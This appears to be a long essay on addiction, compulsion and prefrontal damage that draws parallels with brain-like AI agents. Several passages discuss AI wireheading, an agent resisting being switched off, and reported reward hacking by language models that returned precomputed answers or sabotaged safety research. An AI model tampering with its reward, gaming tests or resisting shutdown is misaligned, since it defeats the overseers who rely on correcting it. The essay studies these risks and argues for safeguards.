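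A badly chosen reward is a different problem from a corrupted signal. Suppose a company rewards its sales agent for every sale, including sales to people who don't understand what they are buying. The agent correctly learns to value those sales as much as the reward function specifies, and it does harm because the company rewarded the wrong thing. With a corrupted signal, the agent would come to overvalue whatever set off the fault, even if the reward function were flawless.

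Most of the animal evidence suggests that drugs act more like a badly chosen reward than a corrupted signal. Blocking occurs with cocaine, and a smaller dose lowered the value of a lever when Redish's model predicted it would rise. Opioid receptors evolved to respond to the body's own chemicals, but heroin also activates them, much as the sales agent's reward also covers sales nobody should have made. A corrupted signal, if it occurs at all, may be limited to a vulnerable minority.

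The two faults can look identical at first. In the table, the drug and the larger reward have the same value for the first five doses. After that, engineers could tell the faults apart by comparing the agent's learned values with the rewards it has actually received, which software can record exactly. The remedies also differ. A penalty for bad sales would soon change the sales agent's behaviour. But if the error can't fall below 0.5, the value would still rise by 0.1 each time, even with a penalty of 10. Engineers would have to repair the learning rule and then correct the values it had already inflated.

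## Addiction: wanting without liking, and agents that seek their own reward

Redish's model gives a drug a single learned value, so it can't easily describe someone who craves a drug but barely enjoys it. The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge instead separate wanting from liking. Wanting is the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, has on behaviour, and liking is the pleasure of getting the reward. Wanting in this sense differs from a considered wish, because a person can feel a strong pull towards a cigarette while sincerely planning to quit.

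Robinson and Berridge proposed the incentive-sensitisation theory of addiction in 1993 and defend it in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2024). The theory combines three claims: repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of some people more reactive, this change lasts for months or years after they stop, and dopamine produces wanting but not liking. If all three are true, a vulnerable person will want the drug more and more without liking it any more than before, and cues will still trigger the wanting long after withdrawal has ended.

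The theory only requires wanting to grow faster than liking, though critics sometimes take it to mean that the pleasure has to fade. Robinson and Berridge cite a ten-year study of drinkers in which people who developed an alcohol use disorder wanted alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high.

### Dopamine and pleasure

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought of dopamine as the brain's pleasure chemical, as many people still do. Berridge tested this idea by watching how rats reacted to tastes. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter. He and his colleagues destroyed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine in the striatum of some rats. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily again, but when sugar water was put in their mouths, they licked their lips as much as ever. In other experiments, raising dopamine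 made rats pursue and eat more food without showing more signs of pleasure.

Rats without dopamine also have great difficulty moving, so they may have failed to eat because they couldn't start an action. The experiments that raised dopamine avoid this problem, and evidence from people supports them. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they say they like it, and people with Parkinson's disease, who have lost much of their dopamine, enjoy milkshakes as much as other people do. But we can't judge from a rat's face how much it likes an injection of heroin, so the evidence about liking drugs comes mostly from what people say.

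Wanting can even attach to something painful. Experimenters stimulated the amygdala of rats near a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Most rats touch such a rod once or twice and then stay away. The stimulated rats kept going back to touch it, and climbed over a barrier to reach it. Robinson and Berridge think this might happen in a few extreme human addictions, but they don't claim it is typical.

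### The salt experiment

Mike Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* that an animal can want something it has only ever found disgusting. Twelve rats learned that when one metal lever came out of the wall, a squirt of water three times as salty as the sea would follow, and they soon turned away from the lever whenever it appeared. A second lever predicted sugar water and a third predicted nothing.

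The experimenters then injected the rats with two drugs that make the brain react as if the body were short of salt, a state these rats had never been in. The next day the salt lever came out, this time without the salt water. The rats went up to it the first time it appeared and sniffed and nibbled it. They hadn't tasted salt since the injections, so they couldn't have learned that it would now be pleasant. They treated the other two levers as before.

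The standard learning equation can't produce this result, because it gives the lever a negative value that only new experience can change. Mike Robinson and Berridge use a model that adjusts the value when the cue appears. Leaving out any later rewards, it is:

value now = r + log κ

Here r is the value learned in the past, and κ represents the current state of the brain and body. Normally κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the value doesn't change. If r is −1 and salt shortage raises κ to 20, the value becomes about −1 + 3 = 2, and the rat approaches. But κ must apply only to cues for salt. If it applied to every cue, the third lever, with an r of 0, would also have become attractive. The equation describes the change in value but does not explain how the brain picks out the cues for salt.

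In *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, Byrnes explains the result the same way he explained the salty cracker, with innate circuits that respond to a prediction of salt according to the body's need. He contrasts this with an experiment by Dickinson and Balleine, in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the rats were later thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty.

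Byrnes suspects that timing explains the difference. The salt water used to arrive the moment the lever withdrew, whereas Dickinson and Balleine's rats had to press, walk over and open a flap before they could drink. He thinks innate circuits respond to signals that fade within seconds, while learned value can support much longer plans. If so, a change in the body would affect an immediate temptation more than a plan for next week.

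In the salt experiment, liking changed along with wanting, so it is not a case of wanting without liking. More than 80 per cent of the rats made pleasure reactions to the lever, and they mostly liked the salt water when they tasted it later that day. The experiment also does not count against reinforcement learning in general. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* describes a learning agent with an added drive that tracks how far its body is from balance, so its need for salt can affect how rewarding salt is.

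Mike Robinson and Berridge argue that if a change in the brain can turn disgust into desire, it could greatly intensify desire for a drug that is already pleasant. That is possible, but rats evolved a specific appetite for salt, whereas no animal has an innate need for cocaine.

### Parkinson's disease and dopamine agonists

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, so doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then develop strong urges to gamble, shop, eat or have sex. These cases are important evidence about people because the patients take the drugs to help them move, not for pleasure.

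Daniel Weintraub and colleagues assessed 3,090 patients in North America. The medical news outlet MDedge reported early results in which 17 per cent of those on agonists had at least one of these problems at the time, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Compulsive gambling, the best-known side effect, was uncommon even among those on agonists, at 3.5 per cent compared with 1.6 per cent of the others.

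The figures are higher when researchers follow patients over time. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among those who had no impulse control disorder at the start, it estimated that 51.5 per cent of people who had ever taken a dopamine agonist would develop one within five years, compared with 12.4 per cent of people who never had. Larger doses and longer treatment were both associated with more of these disorders.

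Doctors didn't assign these treatments at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways. But Parkinson's disease can't be the whole cause, because *Treatment of Prolactinoma* reports similar problems in 8 to 25 per cent of people who take agonists for a benign pituitary tumour.

In Corvol's study, the problems gradually went away after patients stopped taking the agonist. Wirth, Goetsch and colleagues seem to contradict this in *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, where 53.8 per cent of the 78 affected patients they followed still had a problem about four years later. But doctors had considered withdrawing the agonist in only 19 per cent of them, so most were probably still taking it. Stopping can also be hard, and *Rasagiline Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease* describes people who have panic attacks, depression and drug cravings when they reduce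 the dose.

These patients' recovery after stopping the agonist fits the claim that dopamine drives wanting, but fits less well with the claim that sensitisation lasts for years. If the agonist had permanently sensitised them, many of their urges should have continued after they stopped taking it. Robinson and Berridge could reply that the sensitisation is still there but has no effect until something raises dopamine again.

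Another possible explanation is that wanting still matches learned value, but the agonist distorts the learning. Dopamine normally dips when someone loses a bet. An agonist keeps stimulating the receptors during the dip, so a gambler might learn from wins but hardly at all from losses. In 2004 Michael Frank and colleagues found that people with Parkinson's disease learned better from good outcomes than from bad ones while on dopamine medication, and the reverse while off it. A gambler who learned this way would value gambling too highly, much as in the Kalhan model of drug use.

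### Withdrawal, habit and heroin

Many theorists think people with an addiction take drugs mainly to escape withdrawal and other distress. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people do, but note that people also relapse months after withdrawal has ended, and that stopping cocaine often causes only mild symptoms. Other theorists explain addiction as habit, to which Robinson and Berridge reply, much as Redish does, that getting drugs takes planning. Neither reply shows that distress and habit are unimportant, and they don't claim otherwise.

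Heroin is a harder case, because in one brain-scanning study it gave dependent users a euphoric high without any detectable release of dopamine. In another, expecting heroin didn't release any either. Robinson and Berridge (2026) reply in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* that these scans are insensitive, since dopamine may have to rise fivefold to change the signal by 10 per cent. They add that the users had taken methadone a day earlier, so tolerance could have hidden any sensitisation. Two other studies found that opioids released dopamine in people who weren't dependent on them.

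These replies are reasonable, but sensitisation should make the dopamine response unusually strong in people with an addiction, and the scans found no such response in them. If tolerance can explain every negative result, the theory becomes hard to test. Opioid cues activate reward areas in many other scans, but those scans measure blood flow, not dopamine. However, if liking doesn't depend on dopamine, euphoria should be possible without dopamine release. The heroin studies therefore support the distinction between wanting and liking but cast doubt on the proposed cause of addiction.

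### Electrical self-stimulation

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, put electrodes in rats' brains and let the rats press a lever for a brief electric current. One rat pressed about 7,500 times in twelve hours. In later experiments, rats crossed a painfully electrified grid to reach the lever, and some pressed for a whole day without resting. Olds believed he had found the brain's pleasure centres.

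In 1964, Valenstein and Beer gave rats constant access to both food and current for weeks. The rats kept eating and sleeping, unlike in the popular version of the story, where they starve to death. Some rats did go without enough food in a 1965 experiment by Routtenberg and Lindy, in which food and current were available during the same single hour each day. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose the current, but rats with electrodes in the septal area, where Olds and Milner had got their best results, ate enough.

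It isn't clear that the current was pleasant, either. Berridge and Valenstein reported in 1991 that stimulating the hypothalamus made rats eat eagerly without making them show more pleasure at the taste of sugar. If anything, the rats showed more disgust.

The few human cases are also ambiguous. In 1972 the psychiatrist Robert Heath let a young man known as B-19 stimulate his own brain, as part of an unethical attempt to make the man heterosexual. The man pressed the button up to 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the researchers disconnected him. Heath described this as intense pleasure, but Berridge has suggested that the current mostly made the man want more stimulation.

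In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose electrode for chronic pain also gave her erotic sensations. She stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. Sometimes she begged her relatives to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

We can't infer how most people would react from the reports of a few seriously ill people. But the woman's requests to her family suggest that the current could control much of what she did without changing what she thought she ought to do.

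### Agents that could reach their own reward

Wireheading, named after experiments like these, means acting directly on one's own reward signal instead of on the things the signal was meant to track. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, where the agent wants more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, where it cares about nothing else. He thinks almost all humans have something like the weak drive and almost none have the strong one.

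Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever someone presses a red button, which signals the robot through a wire in the wall. If the robot has never learned about the wire, it can't plan to tamper with it, though it might do so by accident.

A second robot knows what the wire does, but Byrnes argues that it may leave the wire alone because it judges plans by the values it has already learned. It has learned to value a pressed button at, say, 10. Breaking into the wall would ruin the button, so the robot gives that plan a value of −5. It may correctly predict that the plan would produce a reward signal of 100, but it has never learned to value the signal itself.

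A third robot has shorted the wire once. Its prediction error was 100 − (−5) = 105. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value it assigns to shorting the wire rose from −5 to 47.5, so next time it will prefer the wire to the button.

*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* gives reasons why the second robot may never learn to value the signal. Learning tends to assign value to whatever came just before an unexpected reward, and the signal arrives too late for that. Blocking can also prevent it. For example, a child who has learned that sweets predict a certain reward already expects that reward by the time she learns which neurons are involved, so there is no prediction error left to make her want those neurons to be active.

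Alex Turner made a related argument, mainly about agents that learn without a model of the world, in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. In his view, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, which shapes what the agent does later but needn't make reward the agent's goal.

Whether this holds for a planner depends on how engineers build it. A planner that ranks its plans by how much reward it forecasts for itself would seek the wire without ever having tried it, if it understood the wire well enough to forecast a reward of 100. Byrnes's agents also learn to predict reward, so his argument holds only if those predictions reflect what has been rewarding in the past rather than everything the agent knows about its own wiring.

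Another reply is that an agent that never stops learning will eventually learn that only the signal satisfies it. It might enjoy a video of someone pressing the button, but the video loses its appeal because no reward follows. Other red buttons lose their appeal for the same reason. Byrnes himself expects this of an AI whose only reward comes from a button. But while the real button works, pressing it always brings the signal, so disappointment alone would never teach the agent to prefer the signal to the button. It would learn the difference only if one occurred without the other, for instance because the wire broke or the agent tampered with it.

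### Refusing heroin

Many people expect heroin to feel wonderful but refuse it because they are afraid of coming to want it. An agent that only maximised reward might refuse too, if it expected illness and poverty to outweigh the pleasure. Offering someone a free and safe supply for life would separate these explanations, because a pure reward maximiser should accept. Many people might well still refuse, but nobody has run the experiment.

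Byrnes's account explains such a refusal well. The woman imagines a future in which she wants heroin more than seeing her children, and she judges it by the values she has now, so it makes no difference that she would be content once she was in it. Turner's account can explain why she isn't already drawn to heroin, since it has never rewarded her, but to fear it, she must also predict how it would change her. The distinction between wanting and liking explains why she can fear the drug without doubting that she would enjoy it.

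Her refusal depends on her having other things to care about. She may also be proud of not taking heroin, and Byrnes would attribute that pride to approval reward. An AI whose only reward came from a button would have no children and no friends whose opinion mattered, so it would have far less reason to refuse.

Not everyone who tries heroin ends up like the third robot. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 per cent become addicted, and that fewer than 4 per cent of patients who take prescribed opioids for pain develop problematic use. Many people with an addiction also stop, as the evidence on recovery showed. Human brains adapt to drugs, and other rewards continue to compete with them. But a reward signal in software needn't weaken with use, and it could be set far higher than any other reward the agent receives.

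Human experience therefore gives some reason to think that an AI could know how to reach its reward signal and decline to do so, but much less reason to rely on this for long. If an agent had a one in a thousand chance each day of triggering the signal by accident, it would have about a two in three chance of doing so within three years. If many copies shared what they learned, one accident could affect them all. These risks are a reason to put barriers between an agent and its reward signal even if the agent has shown no interest in it.

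An AI that became absorbed in its own reward signal might be useless but harmless. If it planned ahead, however, it would have a reason to stop people from switching the signal off, and it might be much better at this than a patient arguing with her family.

### Reward hacking in language models

In 2025, researchers documented many cases of specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in language models. The evaluator METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to make a program run faster. In one attempt, the model found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it instead of computing the answer itself. Later that year, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training also began to sabotage safety research.

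These models interfered with tests, not with the stored number that training uses as reward, so they were more like a student who steals the answers than a rat with an electrode. o3 was also not being trained when METR tested it, so its high score couldn't reinforce the cheating. But in a brain-like AI, each successful hack could make the next one more attractive.

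## Compulsion: repeating an act one judges pointless

People with compulsions often repeat acts that they consider a waste of time and never enjoyed, whereas most people addicted to a drug enjoyed it at some point. The clearest examples come from obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). *Neural mechanisms underlying cognitive inflexibility in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Guo, Neo and McNaughton, 2026) follows the DSM in defining obsessions as unwanted thoughts, urges or images that keep coming back and usually cause distress. Compulsions are acts, including mental acts such as silent counting, that a person feels driven to repeat in response to an obsession or according to rigid rules. The person is trying to reduce distress or prevent something dreadful, but the act has no realistic connection with that aim or is clearly excessive.

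Many people with OCD know that their compulsions are pointless, and according to *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders*, they often describe them as unwanted habits. Others are convinced that the act is necessary. A man who believes his family will fall ill unless he washes forty times is mistaken about the facts, but he isn't acting against his own judgement.

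An ordinary habit, such as locking the front door without thinking, is usually useful and causes no distress. An impulse is a sudden pull towards something attractive, such as an expensive coat, whereas a compulsion usually aims to prevent harm or discomfort. Addiction also tends to start with something attractive, although drug use may become compulsive later. Obsessive-compulsive personality disorder is a separate diagnosis from OCD, given to people with a lasting need for order, perfection and control. They usually think their standards are right and wish others shared them, while someone with OCD may spend hours arranging a shelf and wish they could stop.

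### The devaluation test

Psychologists test whether an action still serves a goal by training it, making its outcome worthless and seeing whether it continues. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the original version, in which hungry rats learn to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then let the rats eat pellets until they are full, or make them ill after they eat some. When the rats return to the lever, no pellets come out, so pressing can't teach them anything new. Rats with moderate training press less than before, which suggests that they remember what the lever produces and no longer want it. Rats with long training keep pressing, which psychologists call a habit.

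The psychologist Claire Gillan and her colleagues adapted the test for people with OCD in *Enhanced avoidance habits in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2014). They gave 25 patients and 25 comparison participants warnings of an electric shock that they could prevent by responding quickly. They then made some of the responses unnecessary. After three practice trials with each warning, both groups could hold back when a response was no longer needed. After 30 more, the patients made more unnecessary responses than the comparison group, although they did not expect a shock any more strongly than the others did.

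*Functional Neuroimaging of Avoidance Habits in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (2015) describes a repeat of the test in a brain scanner, with 37 patients and 33 comparison participants. After 40 trials with each warning, Gillan's team disconnected the electrodes from each person's left wrist and told them that only the right wrist could still get a shock. Fifteen of the patients responded at least once to the warning for the left wrist. The patients understood which warning went with which shock as well as the comparison participants did, but they felt a stronger urge to respond, and those with stronger urges responded more (correlation 0.67).

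More than half of the patients never responded to the left warning, so this can't be true of everyone with OCD. Patients also lost nothing by responding, so one with a slight doubt about the electrodes could sensibly have responded just in case. The ratings from the 2014 experiment count against this explanation, though a questionnaire might miss a very small doubt.

The test also may not measure habit in people. If repetition creates habits, healthy people should fail the test after enough practice. De Wit's team, which included Gillan, tried to show this in five experiments, and none of them did. In one, 36 students practised twice with each warning and 38 practised 33 times, but the group that practised more was no more likely to keep responding. De Wit and colleagues think patients fail the test because they have trouble acting on what they know, not because they form unusually strong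 habits. The scans fit this, because the patients who kept responding had unusual activity in the caudate, a part of the striatum that animals need for goal-directed action.

### Compulsivity and planning

Gillan, Kosinski and colleagues (2016) tested planning directly in *Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control*. In their online game, players chose between two pictures. The left picture led to a blue screen 70 per cent of the time and an orange screen the other 30 per cent, and the right picture did the reverse. On each screen, players made another choice that might win them 25 cents.

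Suppose a player chooses the left picture, lands on the orange screen by chance and wins. A player who repeats whatever won last time will choose left again, while one who plans will choose right, because the right picture leads to the orange screen more often.

Among the first 548 players, planning was 14 per cent weaker for each extra standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary) of OCD symptoms. Gillan and colleagues then tested 1,413 more people and sorted their answers to nine psychiatric questionnaires into three groups of symptoms. One group, drawn from questions about OCD, eating disorders and alcohol, combined compulsive behaviour with intrusive thoughts. Planning was 17 per cent weaker for each extra standard deviation in this score, but showed no such relationship with anxiety and depression. People who called themselves impulsive also planned less, partly because some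 impulsivity questions asked whether they liked puzzles.

The 2016 study relied on volunteers describing their own symptoms. In *Comparison of the Association Between Goal-Directed Planning and Self-reported Compulsivity* (2019), Gillan, Kalanthroff and colleagues therefore studied 285 patients with OCD, generalised anxiety disorder or both. Patients with higher compulsivity scores again planned less, but those with an OCD diagnosis did not plan significantly worse than those with anxiety alone. The more compulsive patients also did worse at abstract reasoning, so weak planning may be part of a wider difficulty with demanding tasks. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the 2016 study found the link even after controlling for IQ.

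The laboratory tasks leave out most of what makes compulsions distressing. *Experience sampling reveals habitual and transdiagnostic properties of compulsivity* (Teckentrup, Fox and colleagues, 2026) studied compulsions in daily life by having 179 people report on one of their own three times a day for six weeks. Of these, 63 tracked behaviours typical of OCD, 52 tracked binge eating and 64 tracked checking their phones. Compulsions were associated about three times as strongly with urges as with obsessive thoughts. Urges also slightly predicted compulsions five hours later, while obsessive thoughts did not.

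Teckentrup and colleagues take this as support for the habit account, since the usual view is that people act to get rid of an obsession. But the question about urges was specific to each person's compulsion, while the question about thoughts covered any repetitive, distressing thought, which gave urges an advantage in the comparison. A thought that led to checking within a minute would also be hard to detect five hours later.

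### Confidence that doesn't guide action

In *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017) tested whether actions diverge from beliefs in OCD. Twenty-four patients with OCD and 25 comparison participants moved an on-screen bucket around a ring to catch particles shot from the centre. Before each shot, they rated how confident they were of catching the particle. The particles landed near one spot, which had a one in eight chance of moving on each trial. A good player moves the bucket a long way after such a change, then less and less as evidence about the new spot builds up.

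The patients moved the bucket too much. When a particle landed 20 degrees away, they typically moved about 10 degrees towards it, while the comparison group moved about 6. Yet the patients' confidence dropped after a change and recovered as evidence built up, as it did in the comparison group. A patient could therefore rightly grow more confident about the spot and still move the bucket towards the latest stray particle. The link between changes in confidence and movements of the bucket was less than half as strong in patients (0.05 against 0.12), and weakest in those with the worst symptoms.

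Vaghi and colleagues standardised each person's ratings before comparing the groups, which removed any difference in overall confidence. *The metacognitive paradox of OCD* (Loosen, Zaboski and colleagues, 2025) reports such a difference. In a game with changing rules, its 29 patients were as accurate as 29 other people but less confident throughout. At the hardest level, the patients' confidence averaged 41, compared with 58 for the others. Yet the patients' confidence rose and fell with the evidence more like an ideal reasoner's than the others' did. People with OCD seem to update their confidence well but start from a lower level.

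Studies have not consistently found a weaker link between confidence and action in more compulsive people. *Consistency within change* reports almost no correlation (−0.004) between symptoms and the strength of the link. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* also reports no weakening, and mentions other small studies of patients that failed to find any. According to *Consistency within change*, more compulsive people in research like *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity*, which used the bucket task with 437 people online, adjusted their confidence less after sudden changes, so at least part of the fault lies in what they believe.

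Even if the split turns out to be rare in patients, an artificial agent could have it. Vaghi and colleagues suggest that beliefs influence a person's actions and their reported confidence by separate routes. Suppose an engineer asks an AI with this design whether a safety check is still needed. The AI honestly and correctly says no, then keeps running the check. Better lie detection wouldn't reveal the problem, because the AI hasn't lied. The engineer would also have to test its behaviour, for example by making the outcome of the check worthless and seeing whether the AI stops.

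### A drive with no signal that the danger is over

Henry Szechtman and Erik Woody proposed a different explanation of OCD in 2004. They think people and other animals have an innate drive to guard against dangers that may not be there, such as infection or a hidden predator. Eating ends hunger, but nothing a person sees can prove that no germs are left. The brain therefore has to produce a feeling of having done enough, and in OCD this feeling is missing or too weak. *Induction of compulsive-like washing by blocking the feeling of knowing* says that people who wash compulsively know their hands look clean but can't feel convinced that their hands are clean.

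*A biological security motivation system for potential threats* places this drive in loops between the cortex and deeper structures, with brainstem signals shutting it down. In Byrnes's terms, at least the shutdown would belong to the Steering Subsystem.

Hinds, Woody, Szechtman and colleagues (2012) tested the theory in *When Too Much Is Not Enough*. They asked 57 patients with washing compulsions and 57 other people to put a hand into a bin, which for some held wet nappies. Everyone then washed for up to 30 seconds, and later for as long as they liked. At each stage, the researchers measured how much heart rate varied with breathing, as a sign of alertness to possible danger.

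The nappies alarmed patients no more than they alarmed other people, which suggests that the patients weren't oversensitive to contamination. But 30 seconds of washing calmed the patients much less. In a second experiment, washing worked normally for 13 patients with checking compulsions, so the problem seems to be limited to the kind of danger a person has compulsions about. The evidence would be stronger if checking had failed to calm these patients, but Hinds and colleagues tested only washing.

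After washing for as long as they liked, the patients with washing compulsions no longer differed significantly from the others on the heart measure, though they were still less satisfied. This suggests the signal is weak rather than absent. The theory may also explain why rituals have rigid rules. In *The Seeking Proxies for Internal States (SPIS) Model of OCD*, rules stand in for feelings a person finds hard to detect. Someone who can't tell when their hands feel clean might instead stop after counting to twenty.

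### Doubting what one already knows

Patients may also stay alarmed after washing because they doubt that it worked. In *Doubting what you already know*, Fradkin, Ludwig and colleagues (2020) propose that people with OCD overestimate how likely things are to have changed since they last looked, so they treat much of the world like a bag with a hole in it. Someone who puts a wallet in such a bag has good reason to keep checking that it is still there.

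Fradkin and colleagues asked 58 people to work out which of three arrows predicted where a target would appear, and the correct arrow changed partway through. People with more OCD symptoms seemed to expect a change at any time, and were more surprised when the arrow they were relying on turned out to be right. They showed no sign of sticking with the old arrow more than others did, which they should have done if OCD made people rigid.

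Newer work supports the general idea but differs on the details. In *Excessive Switching in OCD and Paranoia Arises From Different Deficits in Belief-Updating*, Freeland, Suthaharan and colleagues (2026) analysed how 403 people played an online card game. They traced excessive switching between decks in people with OCD symptoms to slow learning about which deck was best. Abnormal beliefs about how often the decks changed were associated with paranoia instead, which is hard to reconcile with Fradkin's proposal.

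Geana, Boisseau and colleagues (2026) suggest in *OCD Compulsions as Aberrant Integration of Uncertainty* that people with OCD resolve small questions but don't apply the answers to larger ones. They may learn that their hands are clean without feeling any surer that they will stay healthy. Twenty patients and a comparison group of similar size had 210 arrows to shoot at targets from a series of hidden cannons. The cannons clustered around a spaceship, which was worth far more points than a target. Both groups learned to aim at the current cannon, but only the comparison group improved on the first shot at each new cannon, which required learning where cannons tended to be.

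Although players could leave a cannon whenever they liked, the patients usually stayed for all 30 targets and saw only seven cannons. This looks rather like compulsive behaviour, but it also gave them less evidence about the spaceship, so staying too long could explain some of their poor learning.

*Drops in confidence precede symptoms of obsessive-compulsive disorder* reports that people who said they had OCD were more likely to record symptoms after their confidence fell, while symptoms did not predict later drops in confidence. One would expect this order if doubt causes compulsions. The effect disappeared by the second week, perhaps because people recorded too few symptoms.

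### Checking a stove

A woman turns off her stove, looks at the knob and walks to the front door. She then goes back five times to check the stove.

On the habit account, she knows the stove is off, but she has turned back at the door so often that reaching it now triggers the act anyway. The fault is in how her actions are controlled. This account fits the patients who kept responding to a harmless warning, and perhaps those who chased particles. It explains less clearly why the habits are so often about danger. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* adds that making people feel responsible for an outcome can trigger an urge to check, which a simple response to a cue wouldn't explain.

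On Szechtman and Woody's account, she also knows the stove is off, but seeing the knob didn't end her alarm. She goes back because the alarm is unpleasant and checking is the normal way to end it. The fault is in an innate drive, and her planning may be perfectly good. This explains why washing failed to calm the patients who had touched nappies, but not why more compulsive people plan less well in a game about coins, where there is nothing to fear.

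On the uncertainty account, she is no longer sure that the stove is off. Suppose she thinks there is a one in a thousand chance each minute that it has come back on. After ten minutes she will still be 99 per cent sure that it has stayed off. If she thinks the chance is one in twenty, she will be only 60 per cent sure, and going back is sensible. The fault is in her model of the world. This account fits the arrow experiment, but it doesn't easily explain the patients who responded even though they expected a shock no more than anyone else did.

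The accounts predict different remedies for her. If the gas company took the stove away while she watched, she would have nothing left to doubt, but she might still turn back at the door out of habit. If she moved house, the old door would no longer trigger the habit, but her alarm would persist.

People may also check for different reasons. *Deep brain stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder* describes people who perform the same compulsion to prevent harm, to settle a doubt, or because something feels incomplete. Guo and colleagues reviewed 178 studies and concluded that the inflexibility seen in OCD involves poor interaction between several brain networks, not a fault in one. The claim that people with OCD simply form stronger habits now has the least support. There is some evidence for trouble using what they know, for a weak feeling of completion and for excessive doubt, and one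 person could have all three.

### What treatment shows

In exposure with response prevention, a standard psychological treatment for OCD, a person faces whatever triggers the compulsion and doesn't carry it out. For example, they might touch a door handle and then not wash their hands. Washing would briefly relieve their anxiety, and that relief strengthens the compulsion, according to *Impaired midfrontal‑motor theta phase synchronization characterizes maladaptive motivational behavior*. Washing would also keep them from learning that nothing terrible happens when they don't wash.

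*Prolonged avoidance training exacerbates OCD-like behaviors in a rodent model* describes a similar procedure in rats that had learned to avoid a shock. Rats trained for 8 days and for 20 days avoided it equally well. The experimenters then played the warning tone while preventing the rats from making the avoidance response. Afterwards, 37 per cent of the rats trained for 8 days still made the response when they could, compared with 75 per cent of those trained for 20 days. Extending this treatment removed the difference, so people who have had compulsions for many years may simply need longer treatment.

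Response prevention doesn't show which account is right, because it could work by weakening a habit, teaching people that an alarm fades without the ritual, or correcting their belief that things go wrong when they don't check. *Case Report*, from September 2026, describes a more specific attempt, in which two patients allowed themselves one check and then said "END" to replace the missing feeling of completion. They also received magnetic brain stimulation, so we can't tell from their progress whether saying the word helped.

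Surgeons can treat severe OCD that doesn't improve with drugs or psychological treatment by implanting electrodes that deliver rapid electrical pulses deep in the brain. Vaghi and colleagues note that this treatment successfully targets the circuit linking the frontal lobes and striatum, which is good evidence that the circuit matters in OCD. But habits, planning and the security drive proposed by Szechtman and Woody are all thought to depend on such loops, so the treatment's success doesn't favour one account over another either.

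### Counterparts in a brain-like AI

Planning every action from scratch is slow, so an agent may store a rule for what to do in a familiar situation. Engineers call this rule a cached policy. The agent can keep following it after the reason for it no longer applies, as people can with habits.

Suppose a hospital robot learns to clean each trolley twice because a faulty machine keeps leaking on them. It values cleaning once at −5, because of the leaks, and cleaning twice at −1, because of the extra time. Engineers then repair the machine and tell the robot. Its model of the world is now correct, and if asked, it says one cleaning is enough. But its stored values change only with experience, and it never tries cleaning once, so the outdated −5 is never corrected. The engineers could make the robot plan again whenever the facts change. They could also block the second cleaning until the robot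 learned that nothing went wrong, much as in response prevention.

A drive with no stopping signal would be more dangerous. Suppose the reward function instead deducts points every minute in proportion to the contamination that the robot's sensors detect. The sensors are too sensitive to read zero, and more cleaning always lowers the reading a little. Cleaning forever is then the best plan, and a cleverer robot would only find better ways to do it. Response prevention wouldn't help, because the penalty would continue while the robot stood idle. The robot would also have a reason to get around anyone who tried to stop it. The engineers would have to change the reward function so that a low enough reading counted as clean.

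## Prefrontal damage: knowing the better choice and not making it

Some people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex make the worse choice in large decisions, such as whether to stay in a job or whom to trust with their savings, even though they can often explain which choice would be better. The problem is similar to compulsion, but compulsions usually involve much smaller acts, such as washing or checking.

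The most famous patient with prefrontal damage is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. In 1848, when he was 25, an explosion drove an iron bar more than a metre long through his cheek and out of the top of his head. He survived, but his doctor, John Harlow, wrote in 1868 that a capable and well-balanced man had become fitful, profane and unable to stick to a plan. The historian Malcolm Macmillan found little evidence for later accounts of Gage as a drunken drifter who never held a proper job again. Gage spent years driving stagecoaches in Chile, which took skill and reliability, so he may have recovered much of what he had lost. Nobody examined his brain when he died in 1860, so researchers have had to estimate the damage from his skull.

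The neurologist Antonio Damasio and his colleagues at the University of Iowa studied a much better documented patient, whom they called EVR. He was the comptroller of a home-building firm, according to *Gender and Hemispheric Asymmetries in Acquired Sociopathy*. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) reports that EVR had been careful and responsible, but after surgeons removed a brain tumour when he was 35, he lost work because he was unreliable and disorganised. He went bankrupt in an ill-advised business venture, his long marriage ended, a new relationship soon failed, and he had to move in with his parents. Yet he did at least as well as other people on almost every standard test of language, intelligence and attention.

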